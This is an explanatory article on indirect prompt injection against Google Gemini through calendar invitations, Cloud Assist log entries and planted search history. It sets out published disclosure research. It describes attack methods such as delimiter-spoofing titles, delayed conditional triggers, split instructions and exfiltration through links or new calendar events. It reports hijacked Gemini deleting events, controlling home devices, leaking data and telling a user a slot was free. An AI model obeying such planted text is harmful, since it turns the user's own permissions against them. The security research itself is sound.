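# Prompt injection into Google Gemini through calendar invitations, cloud logs and search history

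## How text from outsiders reaches an AI assistant

Google Gemini is a family of large language models, and also the name of the assistants that Google builds on them. These assistants read a user's data, such as mail, calendar and files, and can act through tools, for example to draft a reply, delete a meeting or switch on a lamp. Prompt injection is an attack on such assistants in which somebody writes text that the model follows as an instruction. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers at the security companies SafeBreach, Tenable and Miggo Security, and at Tel Aviv University and the Technion in Haifa, showed that outsiders could get such text into places few people think of as input to an AI, including calendar invitations, cloud server logs and a user's search history. They disclosed the flaws to Google, and the published accounts describe all of them as fixed. People who test AI products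 disagree about whether an automated tool would have found these flaws or somebody had to study Gemini first.

### One stream of text

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text it bases each prediction on is called its context. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email. At first the context holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the request. The email is not there yet, so the model writes a function call, a piece of structured text that ordinary software outside the model recognises and runs. That software fetches the email and adds its text to the context, and the model runs again on the full context.

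Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, write this second run as a formula. With their symbols shortened to single letters it reads:

y = M(combine(u, d, a))

Here u is the user's request, d is private data in the context, a is text that an attacker planted in the fetched material, and y is the output of the model M. M receives u, d and a as a single input, although up to three parties may have written it. The attack succeeds if y contains a function call that leaks d, such as one that forwards the user's mail. The attacker sees neither d nor the exact wording of u, so they must find an a that works on average over the requests and secrets likely to turn up. They can test candidates on invented requests and secrets. None of this requires access to the victim's account.

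A model may follow instructions hidden in outside text because it has no separate category for data, only a sequence of tokens to continue. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The operator instructs the model to judge whether a candidate meets the requirements, and the CV is supposed to be data. A candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it may get approved. The operator can make this attack harder by putting tags around the CV to show where it begins and ends, but the tags are more tokens in the same sequence. A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more capably are in some cases easier to attack.

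The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, when attacks on chatbots usually came from the person typing. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) classify the attacks by the user's role. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, someone else places instructions in material the assistant reads, and the user is the victim. A single web page containing such instructions can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

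Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe the indirect attack in full, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built test applications on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with mock tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a finished product whose workings they could not inspect. Planted text steered both the test applications and Bing Chat. An attacker could leave the text where a search would find it, email it to an assistant that processes the inbox, trick users into pasting it themselves, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

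They observed that Bing Chat at the time ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safety rules, but that such a prompt worked when it came in through retrieved text. In testing, a refusal in the chat box is therefore poor evidence of how the same product will handle the same sentence in a web page.

### Four questions about anything an assistant reads

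An ingestion surface is any store or feed whose text can enter the assistant's context. Its danger depends on who can write to it, which fields they can write in, what triggers the assistant to read it, and what the assistant can do at that moment.

Who can write to a data source depends on its write path, the route by which an outsider's text gets in. A mailbox has an obvious write path, since anyone who knows the address can send something to it, while a folder of private notes may have none.

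A calendar entry has a title, a description, a location and a guest list, and a product may pass only some of these to the model, so it matters which field holds the injected text. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), the study behind the calendar attacks, describes injections in event titles, email subjects and the names of shared files, all of which an assistant is likely to read out when a user asks for a list.

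The trigger is the user's request or click that makes the assistant read the planted text. Nassi and colleagues score attacks from 0 to 3 by the trigger they need. An attack that needs no action from the user scores 3. One that waits for an everyday request, such as asking for the next meetings, scores 2, and one that waits for a rarer request, such as asking for recent documents, scores 1. An attack that needs the user to supply information scores 0.

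The amount of harm depends on what the assistant can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's invitation would have only the stranger's privileges, but the Gemini assistants of early 2025 did not work this way.

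The familiar case is a web page that the user asks an assistant to summarise, since the site's owner can write anything on it. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested this with Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the page on the screen if the user had switched this on. They put their instructions in an HTML comment, a part of the page's source that browsers do not display, so a visitor would have seen nothing odd. The attack began when the user asked the sidebar a question. Bing Chat could run searches, write links and hold a conversation, which was enough for the attack to work.

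In one session with Bing Chat, the researchers played a user who asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and job. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website. The link's address contained the name in scrambled form, so a click would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. A link used this way is an exfiltration channel, a route for sending private data to an attacker. The planted text contained only the goal and an instruction to be discreet, and the model generated the small talk itself. The researchers kept the poisoned pages on their own machines and played the victim themselves, so the tests show that text on a page can take over the conversation, but not how many real visitors would have clicked.

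Very little of this required studying Bing Chat in particular, because a sidebar that summarises web pages clearly has to read them, and anyone can publish a web page. Tests that use web pages are therefore natural to automate. An endpoint scanner is a tool that sends many test inputs to an AI application's interface and grades the replies. Some scanners also do seeding, which means placing test instructions in material the assistant will read, such as a document or a web page. Server logs and past searches are less obvious routes, so somebody has to do reconnaissance to find out whether the product reads them, who can write to them and what makes it read them.

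### Older flaws of the same shape

Web security specialists have known for decades that stored text can do damage when a program reads it later. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers cross-site scripting. In the stored variety, an attacker gets a script into a database, forum or visitor log that the application trusts. The application later includes the stored text in a web page, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens that page, using that person's session. If that person is the site's administrator, the script can use the administrator's rights.

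Outsiders can also put text into logs. *Log Injection*, from the volunteer web security project OWASP, gives the example of a program that expects a number but logs whatever it receives. An attacker sends a value with line breaks in it, and the log then shows an extra, apparently genuine entry recording that a user logged out. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University warns that a script planted in a log may run when an administrator opens the log in a browser, and can send the attacker the administrator's cookie.

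Stored cross-site scripting closely resembles indirect prompt injection. In both, an outsider with few rights writes something that is stored, and it takes effect when a program with more rights reads it for a person who did nothing unusual. Anyone who has looked for stored cross-site scripting flaws would recognise at least three of the four questions above.

Prompt injection differs from cross-site scripting and SQL injection in how it can be repaired. HTML and SQL, the language of databases, have fixed grammars, so a programmer can state exactly which characters would turn data into code and neutralise them. MITRE's entry gives the example of a typed heart, a "less than" sign followed by a 3. A chat site should accept it, but the sign also opens an HTML tag, so the site has to encode it in a form that browsers display without interpreting as code. According to MITRE, proper encoding of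 this kind is the most effective protection against cross-site scripting. Databases have parameterised queries, which send the user's text separately from the command so that the database engine cannot execute the text, whatever it contains.

English has no character that marks text as an instruction. David C notes that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will not stop attacks. Other defences detect suspicious text, train the model to prefer its operator's instructions, or mark which passages are data. In his view, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Shi and colleagues, who have to defend Gemini, are only a little more hopeful. They report that training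 on attack examples made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably hurting its performance elsewhere, but they accept that training alone will not fully solve the problem.

Brodt and colleagues add that a language model, unlike a database, can respond differently to the same input, so it may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Testers and defenders can therefore conclude little from a single failed attempt. Brodt and colleagues also think the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection mostly stays inside the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access. For an assistant, that can include somebody's mail, phone and house.

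### The Gemini products and how they are built

What outside text can make Gemini do depends on which Gemini product reads it. Nassi and colleagues studied three: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app, and the Gemini version of Google's voice assistant, Google Assistant. The three share a basic design but have different tools. Through the mobile app, users can control lights, locks and other connected devices at home. On Android, Gemini can also open other installed apps. The researchers could not make it do this elsewhere because opening apps depends on permissions that Android grants.

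Gemini Cloud Assist is a separate product for people who run software on Google's cloud platform. It answers questions about their systems, including what a log entry means. Its users are typically engineers with broad permissions over a company's infrastructure.

Citron (2025), in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*, announced search personalisation for the Gemini app in March 2025 as an experiment that would connect Gemini to the user's Google apps, starting with Search history. Google's *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant and gets suggestions based on recent searches about food. The user has to opt in. After that, according to MacRumors' *Google Gemini Can Now Use Your Search History to Provide Personalized Responses* (2025), Gemini uses the history only when the model determines that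 it would help. So when a user asks about dinner without mentioning the history, the model determines whether the assistant reads it.

In early 2025, according to Nassi and colleagues, Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant all relied on one central model, the orchestrator, which was a general Gemini model such as 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro. The orchestrator handled the conversation with the user, broke each request into tasks and gave each task to an agent, a specialised component with its own tools. To arrange a meeting with a colleague, for example, it would call the Google Calendar agent, which had separate tools for finding free time and sending the invitation. Other agents handled Gmail, Google Drive and Google Home, or looked things up in YouTube and Google Maps. An agent for the phone's utilities opened apps and web addresses. The assistant also stored the current conversation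 and kept a longer-lasting memory that included facts the user had asked it to save.

Google had built two barriers into this design. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, so the Calendar agent cannot call the Home agent by itself. Each agent also works in a private context, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's final output. In theory, these barriers confine hostile text to the agent that fetched it.

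In practice, text from outsiders gets through in an agent's output. To be useful, an agent that looks up this week's meetings has to return their titles, including any that a stranger wrote. Those titles then sit in the orchestrator's context beside the user's own words, and the orchestrator can start any agent. Nassi and colleagues exploited this by wording the planted text as a condition, to take effect when the user next typed something ordinary such as a thank-you, so that the second agent started in a later turn. Brodt and colleagues explain that this delay helps against systems that fix their plan before they read untrusted material and refuse to change it while they carry it out, because an instruction that waits for the next turn becomes part of a new plan.

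## Calendar invitations: text that outsiders may send by design

A calendar invitation is a message from one person that appears among another person's appointments. Google Calendar accepts invitations from people outside the user's company or circle of friends because users need to arrange meetings with clients, dentists and new acquaintances. The sender writes the title and description, so an assistant that reads out the week's events regularly reads text written by other people, some of whom may be strangers.

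Nassi and colleagues used this to attack Gemini in early 2025. They reported the flaws through Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and asked Google employees they knew of to pass the report on. Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. The researchers and Google met by video on 6 March, Google supplied a statement for the paper on 26 June, and the study came out in August.

### From the invitation to the orchestrator

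The attacker in the study needs the victim's email address and a way to send an invitation, but not expertise in machine learning or access to Gemini's internals. Nassi and colleagues describe fairly ordinary people: a boss or spouse who wants to know where somebody is, a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer with something to promote, or an obsessive fan who wants to watch a celebrity.

The attacker creates an event, writes instructions in its title and invites the victim. If the victim's settings allow it, Google Calendar adds the event to the victim's schedule without a click. Nothing more happens until the victim asks Gemini an everyday question, such as what is on this week. The Calendar agent then fetches the events, including the planted title, and passes them to the orchestrator. In most of the tests, the harmful action happened only after the victim's next reply.

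The planted event titles began with text that looked like the end of the event list and the start of a new instruction. Next came a role for Gemini and commands for it to follow. Someone who opened the calendar would probably have noticed such an odd title, but the attack works on people who ask Gemini about their events instead.

Security researchers usually classify attacks by how many clicks they need from the victim. Nassi and colleagues call theirs a "1/2-click" attack. Strictly, it is a one-click attack, because the victim has to ask Gemini about their meetings or mail, but people check these several times a day and would have asked anyway. Reaching more victims takes almost no extra effort, since the attacker only has to invite more people.

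Calendar invitations were the main route of attack, though the researchers also used email subject lines in two tests. Their summary table lists a shared document as the route for several attacks that, according to the paper's text, began with an invitation.

### Which invitations reach the calendar

The first step, getting an invitation onto the target's calendar, depends on the Google Calendar setting "Add invitations to my calendar". According to Google's help page, "From everyone" adds all invitations automatically, "Only if the sender is known" automatically adds only those from senders the user has some connection with, and "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds an event only after the user has answered the invitation.

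Google introduced the stricter choices because of spam, years before Gemini could read anyone's calendar. In December 2021, Google (2021) announced an option to keep events off the calendar until the user responds. It was off by default, and company administrators could not control it. The known-senders option came later, and Engadget described it as a fix Google had promised three years earlier. Until then, Engadget noted, people could only stop unwanted events by turning off automatic entries.

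The known-senders setting would stop an invitation from a complete stranger. According to Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam*, known senders include people in the user's contacts, people in the same organisation and people with whom the user has previously interacted, for example by sending emails "to or from" them. That wording doesn't make clear whether a single unanswered email from a stranger is enough to make the sender known. The setting also lets through people the user knows, and Nassi and colleagues note that some of them could be attackers, such as a spouse or boss who wants to find out where the user is, or a former friend who wants to open the windows and steal from the apartment.

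They also argue that most users never change the default. They offer no survey, but it's a reasonable guess, and it makes the default important. Sources disagree about what that default is. Oliveira (2025), in *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar*, a guide for Brown University, calls "From everyone" Google's default. Techlicious described the same default in 2026, in a report on a fraud advisory Google issued that June. But ABC7 Chicago's *Scammers mimic Google invites with phishing links to deceive and defraud* (2026) reports that the known-senders setting comes switched on for new consumer accounts. Calendly, a scheduling company whose customers' bookings depend on the setting, also says in *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, that Calendar by default adds only events from senders the user has dealt with before. These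 reports could all be right if Google changed the default for new accounts and left older ones alone. In that case, an account from early 2025, when the researchers ran their tests, would most likely have accepted invitations from everyone.

The strictest setting gives the most protection, and *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) recommends it to readers worried about Gemini. The setting still leaves two gaps. Changing it affects only new invitations, so events already on the calendar stay there until the user deletes them. And when users choose to add events only after responding, Google emails them every invitation, even if the organiser chose not to send an email. This puts the attacker's text in the mailbox, which Gemini can also read.

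Many strangers still use this route, although they usually target the human reader. TechSpot's *PSA*, from October 2026, reports that the security company Sublime saw phishing by calendar invitation grow by about 33,000% between May and September. A percentage that large mostly reflects a tiny count in May. This phishing works because calendar services handle invitations separately from email, so an event can appear on the calendar even after the spam filter has caught the message that carried it.

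### What the researchers made Gemini do

Nassi and colleagues sort 14 attack scenarios into five classes, according to how far the planted text reaches.

The first class of attack, short-term context poisoning, affects only the current conversation, and every other attack in the study starts with it. In one test, the user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, and it read out abuse that included a false medical diagnosis and a wish that the user would die. In another, Gemini recommended that the user put money into a particular Kickstarter project and supplied the link.

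In long-term memory poisoning, an instruction gets into Gemini's store of saved facts and keeps working after the first conversation has ended. The result is disinformation; for example, the assistant may always speak well of a certain investment.

In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the hostile text carries out the attack with another of its own tools. The user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and the Calendar agent then deleted one of them at random. The researchers also got it to add events. Google's rule that agents may not start one another did not prevent these attacks, because the same agent fetched the text and acted on it.

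Automatic agent invocation takes the attack from one agent to another. A calendar title led the orchestrator to start the Google Home agent, which opened the connected windows in an apartment. Other titles switched on the boiler and the lights. (The title that the paper prints for the lights is in fact about the window, presumably through a copying mistake, so for that test readers have to rely on the video and the screenshots.)

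The last class, automatic app invocation, extends beyond Gemini to other apps on an Android phone, which have their own permissions. In one test, a calendar title made the phone open Zoom, join the researchers' meeting and stream video of the user. The researchers got the same result with an email. Other titles opened a web page in the phone's browser, which started a file download and revealed the phone's IP address. The researchers used that address to work out the user's approximate location.

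The researchers also used the browser to steal data. They first sent an invitation that made Gemini include a link in its answers to questions about the calendar, with the titles of the day's events written into the web address. A second invitation made Gemini open that link, and the researchers' server logged the request, which contained the titles of six meetings. They obtained the subject of one of the user's emails in a similar way, by planting instructions in an email's subject line.

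Nassi and colleagues claim to have demonstrated all 14 scenarios, but three of them were not new tests. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already planted false memories in Gemini's web app, so they include disinformation for completeness and did not repeat his test. For phishing, they cite the Kickstarter test and say the link could also have led to a page that collects passwords. That seems right about the link, but nobody tested whether users would type anything in.

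The worm, a program that spreads by itself from one victim to the next, is the most speculative of the 14. Nassi and colleagues reason that an attacker who can take data from a mailbox could take the addresses of the user's contacts and send those contacts the same planted text. Each new victim would supply more addresses. In the test, however, the researchers extracted the subject of one email. They did not collect a list of contacts or send the text to a second person, and a worm needs both steps to work reliably many times in a row.

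The researchers carried out the remaining 11 scenarios themselves, using only their own accounts, homes and phones. Google has since replaced the models that Gemini used at the time. The evidence is video recordings of successful attacks. These show that the attacks were possible, but the paper gives no success rate.

### How the study scores the risk

To assess the risk of these threats, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that tells car manufacturers how to rate threats to a vehicle's computers. Their version covers threats to people who use AI assistants. They rated each threat for impact and likelihood, then used a grid to combine the two ratings into a level of risk.

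The impact rating considers money, daily life, safety and privacy, and takes the worst of the four. Opening a user's window, for example, is rated minor for daily life because the user can shut it again, severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the user at home. The attack's overall impact is therefore critical because of the photographs, though most people would probably consider the burglar worse.

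Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + window of opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

Nassi and colleagues score the factors twice, first for Gemini as they found it and then for Gemini with the defences they propose.

| Factor | Gemini as tested | With the proposed defences |
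|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate-level AI expert) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how Google built the assistant) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (up to a year) |
| User interaction | 2 (an everyday request) | 2 (an everyday request) |
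| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The study rates an attack "very likely" if its average score is 2.4 or more, as it is for nearly all the attacks on the unprotected Gemini. The exception is phishing, which requires the victim to type in personal details. Its score for user interaction therefore drops to 0 and its average to 2.17, which makes it "likely". With the proposed defences, the average of 1.17 is in the "unlikely" band, from 0.6 to 1.2.

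These numbers are judgements, even though they are given to two decimal places. No one counted attacks or timed an attacker. A small change in one score can also move an attack into a different band. If an attacker needed less than a month to get round the defences instead of most of a year, the score for preparation time would rise from 0 to 1, the average would rise to 1.33, and the attack would move up to "moderately likely". On the study's grid, that single point would raise the risk of an attack with critical impact from medium to high.

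The formula also leaves out whether the invitation reaches the calendar, which depends on the victim's settings, and how often the model follows the injected instructions. Both matter a great deal in practice. The figure of "under a day" for preparation assumes that the attacker already has a title that works, so it excludes the time spent finding out what Gemini reads and which wording works.

The second column assumes five defences working together. Google would check each agent's inputs and outputs for warning signs, such as offensive words or the symbol that calls up an agent. It would require the user's confirmation before Gemini acts on outside material. It would run a request twice, once with the outside material and once without, and stop if the results differed. The other two defences keep each agent's context private and prevent agents from starting one another. Gemini already had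 both in early 2025, and the attacks got through because the agent's output still reached the orchestrator. The new protection would have to come mainly from the first three defences and a further rule that an agent must ask the user before it uses a second tool in the same run.

The most widely repeated figure from this exercise is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Of the 14 threats in the paper, four rank as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low, so the share ranked high or above is 10 out of 14, or 71%. The summary table has 15 rows because it lists the Zoom attack twice, once starting from an invitation and once from an email. Counting both gives 11 out of 15, or 73%.

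A second slip is that the text gives spam and disinformation the same impact and likelihood, yet rates spam a medium risk and disinformation a low one. Neither mistake affects the overall result much. Without the three scenarios that the researchers did not newly demonstrate, eight of the remaining 11 are rated high or worse, which also rounds to 73%. The percentage is only as reliable as the scores behind it, though, and a user without connected windows or an Android phone faces fewer of the threats.

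### "Theoretical" or practical

The paper and Google describe the attacks in ways that can't both be right for all 14 scenarios. The paper's subtitle calls them "practical and dangerous". In a statement printed in the paper at the company's request, Google thanks the authors for a paper on "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques".

The word "theoretical" suits the worm, which has been argued for but not demonstrated. It is hard to apply to the attack that turned on a boiler in a researcher's apartment after he thanked his phone. Google uses the word again in the longer version of its statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair publish on the study's website, but credits the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google also sped up work on several defences in response, which companies rarely do for a purely theoretical problem. Perhaps Google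 meant that nobody was known to have used the technique against real users. Neither the paper nor the statement reports any victims.

Nassi and colleagues set out partly to disprove a common belief among security professionals that attacking AI systems requires inside access to the model, expensive hardware and specialist training. Years of academic work on image recognition had encouraged this belief, since researchers in that field often assumed full access to the model and computed tiny changes to a picture that would fool it. The calendar titles required none of these things. The evidence for this is strong, because the titles are short passages of mostly ordinary English and they worked on a finished product. The researchers hoped to make the industry take the danger to AI assistants seriously, as the 2015 remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee had done for connected cars.

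Calling the attacks "practical" implies less about their consequences. An outsider who sent a few hundred such invitations in early 2025 would have reached some people with the strict calendar setting, some who never asked Gemini about their day, and many with no connected appliances. The study shows that an attacker could have succeeded against a suitable victim, but it cannot show how many such victims there were.

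### Miggo's new calendar event

After Google's earlier repairs, the application security company Miggo described another way to use a calendar invitation against Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) dates Miggo's report to 19 January 2026. By then Google had confirmed and fixed the flaw.

Miggo's researchers put their text in the event's description, the longer field below the title. They instructed Gemini to summarise all the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, then create a new calendar event with the summary in its description, and finally tell the user that the time slot was free, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), which draws on the report by Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research.

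The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini something like whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the one with the planted description, and followed the instructions in it. The user saw only a short, plausible reply, but Gemini had also created a calendar event describing the user's private meetings.

The attacker still had to read that event. According to Miggo, the new event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SiliconANGLE has "some" instead of "many", and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* omits the condition. The condition matters because people can share their calendars at different levels. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, somebody who may only check when a user is available cannot see the details of events, so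 an attacker would have needed wider access to read the stolen summary. A colleague would often have had that access in a company where staff can see each other's calendars in full, but a stranger normally would not, even though a stranger could have sent the invitation. The attack therefore looks most useful to someone inside the organisation who wants to know about meetings marked private.

Miggo also overstates how little the victim had to do. The user had to ask Gemini about their schedule, which scores 2 out of 3 on the scale that Nassi and colleagues use, the same as their own attacks. Yet Miggo's report, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), describes the attacker reading the data "without the target user ever taking any action", and an announcement for a later webinar, Miggo's *Don’t Accept This Invite! How We Weaponized Google Calendar to Break Gemini*, describes a theft without the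 user lifting a finger. The user did nothing careless, though, and a warning to avoid suspicious links would not have helped.

Both thefts of meeting data began with an invitation that anyone could send, but they differed at almost every later step.

| | Nassi and colleagues | Miggo, as told by Security Boulevard |
|---|---|---|
| Field with the planted text | Event titles, in two invitations | Event description, in one invitation |
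| Trigger | A question about the calendar, then a further reply | A question about the calendar |
| Data taken | Titles of six meetings | Summary of a day's meetings, including private ones |
| Exfiltration channel | A web address opened in the phone's browser | The description of a new calendar event |
| What the attacker needed to receive it | A web server that logs requests | Permission to see the details of the victim's events |

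For a defender, the most important difference between the attacks is the channel through which data escapes. In the 2025 attack, the data went to an unfamiliar website, and a filter that inspects links has a fair chance of stopping that. In Miggo's attack, the data never left Google Calendar. Gemini wrote it to the calendar using a normal function of the product, and the sharing settings let the attacker read it. The Hacker News quotes the security company Praetorian on the general problem that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a possible way out for data, however tightly the designers lock down the chat window.

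The wording also differed. The 2025 titles imitated the end of a data listing and assigned Gemini odd roles, which a filter could look for. Miggo's text read like a request the user might well have made, since people do ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. SecurityWeek reports Eliyahu as saying that the text was harmless in form and became harmful only when Gemini carried it out with the user's permissions. A filter that checked the text without information about its author would have had little basis for flagging it.

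Google had added several layers of defence after the first study, but Eliyahu told BleepingComputer, in remarks repeated by Android Authority, that his team could still manipulate Gemini's reasoning to get past its active security warnings. For the score of 1.17, Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker facing good defences would need a cluster of processors, an AI expert and months of preparation. Miggo got past Google's defences with a polite request in plain English. This bears on the estimate but doesn't refute it, because Google's defences were not identical to the five that Nassi and colleagues proposed.

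## Cloud logs and search history: text recorded as a by-product

Log entries and search histories are by-product records, which are text that a system writes down while doing other work. Unlike calendar invitations, they aren't messages sent to anyone. A server writes a log entry while it answers a web request, and Google adds a query to a user's search history while it looks up the results. These records often include words from outside the system.

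Engineers want such records to be faithful, because a log that left out strange requests would not help them investigate those requests. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated investigation of cloud break-ins, lists some of the strings that outsiders choose and cloud providers store unchanged, such as file names, request parameters and the name a visiting program gives for itself. The paper accepts that providers should record all this faithfully. But any program that reads the log then also reads the attacker's words, and if that program is a language model, the danger is the same as with a hostile document.

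Tenable's *The Trifecta*, published on 30 September 2025, describes two attacks that reached Gemini through text recorded as a by-product, and a third flaw that let private data out. Google had fixed all three by then. Tenable credits Liv Matan with the findings and had already published advisories on the first two in March and July.

### A web request that ends up in a prompt

When a browser requests a page from a server, it also sends a few lines of information called headers. One of them, the User-Agent header, names the browser and its version. The server cannot check that this information is accurate. Whoever writes the program that sends the request chooses the header's text and can put a paragraph of English there instead.

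Google's cloud platform stores details of such requests in a service called Cloud Logging. Engineers read the entries in Log Explorer, where they can click a button to have Gemini Cloud Assist explain one. Tenable noticed that Cloud Assist read the raw entries, including the headers, and tested whether it would follow an instruction in one.

The researchers attacked a mock victim's Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs whenever a request for it arrives. They sent the function a request with instructions in the User-Agent header, which Cloud Logging stored as usual. A log entry is structured text, with brackets marking where each part begins and ends. The planted header started with characters that appeared to close those brackets, so that Gemini would read the rest as an instruction rather than as part of the record. The calendar titles of early 2025 imitated the end of a list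 of events for the same reason.

Strangers can write to these logs because a public-facing service has to receive a request before it can accept or reject it. According to Tenable, the service only has to be reachable over the network, even if callers need permission to use it. So a rejected request could presumably still leave an entry. The attacker needs no account and no email address. Tenable lists ten Google Cloud services where it says this works, including load balancers and file storage, and notes that an attacker could "spray" requests across all the public-facing services on Google's cloud to find victims.

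The engineer could trigger the attack by pressing the button or asking Cloud Assist anything that made it look at the logs. Tenable's examples include routine questions, such as which function ran last or why an app works for some users and not others. But a busy service produces many log entries, most of which interest nobody, so a single planted entry could easily go unread.

The interface made the planted text hard to notice. Cloud Assist showed only the beginning of the prompt it had built from the log entry. To see the rest, including the attacker's instructions, the engineer had to open a section called "Additional prompt details". Few would have looked, since an engineer who asks for an explanation usually wants to avoid reading the raw entry. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch a "perception gap". The paper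 is about digital forensics, where the suspect may have written the evidence. The examiner, the ordinary software tools and the model each read the same file differently, so an instruction can reach the model without the examiner seeing it.

In Tenable's test, Gemini included the attacker's message and a phishing link in its summary of the log entry, presenting the link as part of its own explanation. A video of the test shows the attacker obtaining the mock victim's login details. The researchers played both parts, so the test doesn't show how many engineers would have clicked the link and entered a password. An engineer has more reason to trust a link in an official tool's summary than one in an email from a stranger.

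Tenable also describes a more alarming attack but reports no test of it. Cloud Assist could query other Google services, including one that lists a customer's cloud assets. Tenable suggests that an attacker could have told Gemini to look up all the public assets, or mistakes in the access permissions, and put the results into a link. The post says this "should be possible" because Gemini has permission to query assets. Tenable's advisory on the flaw, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), says that attackers may also carry out unauthorised actions or gain elevated access through Gemini's integrations. However, its steps for reproducing the flaw end with a misled user, and Tenable rates the risk as medium.

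Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, two months before Nassi and colleagues reported the calendar attacks. Google confirmed it on 2 January, paid a bounty in February and said on 5 March that it had fixed the problem. Cloud Assist no longer displays clickable links in its log summaries, so if the model writes a link, the engineer sees plain text with the web address visible. The fix removes the demonstrated way of harming the engineer, but the log entry is still in the model's context.

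### Searches the user never made

Tenable reported the second flaw on 4 April 2025, weeks after Google introduced search personalisation, an optional feature that lets Gemini consult a user's past searches. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) explains how a web page could add entries to a user's search history.

The victim had to visit a page that the attacker controlled. A script on the page sent the browser to Google Search with a query the attacker had chosen, as if the victim had clicked a link to search results. Google received the query and added it to the victim's history. Before the results page could load, the script stopped the navigation, so the browser stayed on the attacker's page and the script could send another query. The script had to wait long enough for Google to log the search, but not so long that the browser left the page.

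An attacker would have preferred to load the search results in a frame, a smaller page embedded in the visible one, but Tenable ruled this out because Google appeared to log a search only if the whole browser tab went to the results. The blog post sometimes refers to the victim's browser or Chrome history, but according to the advisory the queries ended up in the victim's Google Search history, which Gemini consults.

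The method resembles cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Because of that login, the other site carries out the request, which might change the email address on the visitor's account. In Tenable's attack, the request also came from the victim's browser, and Google could not tell from the request that a script had sent it.

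Websites usually prevent request forgery by including a secret code in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it. This works for a form that changes a password, but a search engine can hardly require a code, since anyone is supposed to be able to link to a page of results. The protection also seemed unnecessary, because a search isn't meant to change anything important. A search does add an entry to the user's history, but that hardly mattered until an assistant started to read the history and act on it.

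In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its authority, such as the browser in a request forgery. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai et al., 2026) concludes that a language model reading logs is inherently a confused deputy.

Gemini did not process planted searches that were too long or that included certain characters, so Tenable's researchers divided their instructions among several searches. Their published example uses three: the first to tell Gemini to follow the instructions, the second to introduce a made-up word that stands for the user's saved information, and the third to specify what Gemini should print when the user says hello. A long, active search history was also a problem, which the researchers solved by flooding the victim's history with planted searches. They say this made the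 attack much more reliable, but they give no success rate.

When the mock victim greeted Gemini, it replied with a link whose address contained facts that Gemini had saved about the victim. According to the advisory, these can include the user's name, location, preferences and past activities. If the victim clicked the link, the browser would send them to the attacker's server.

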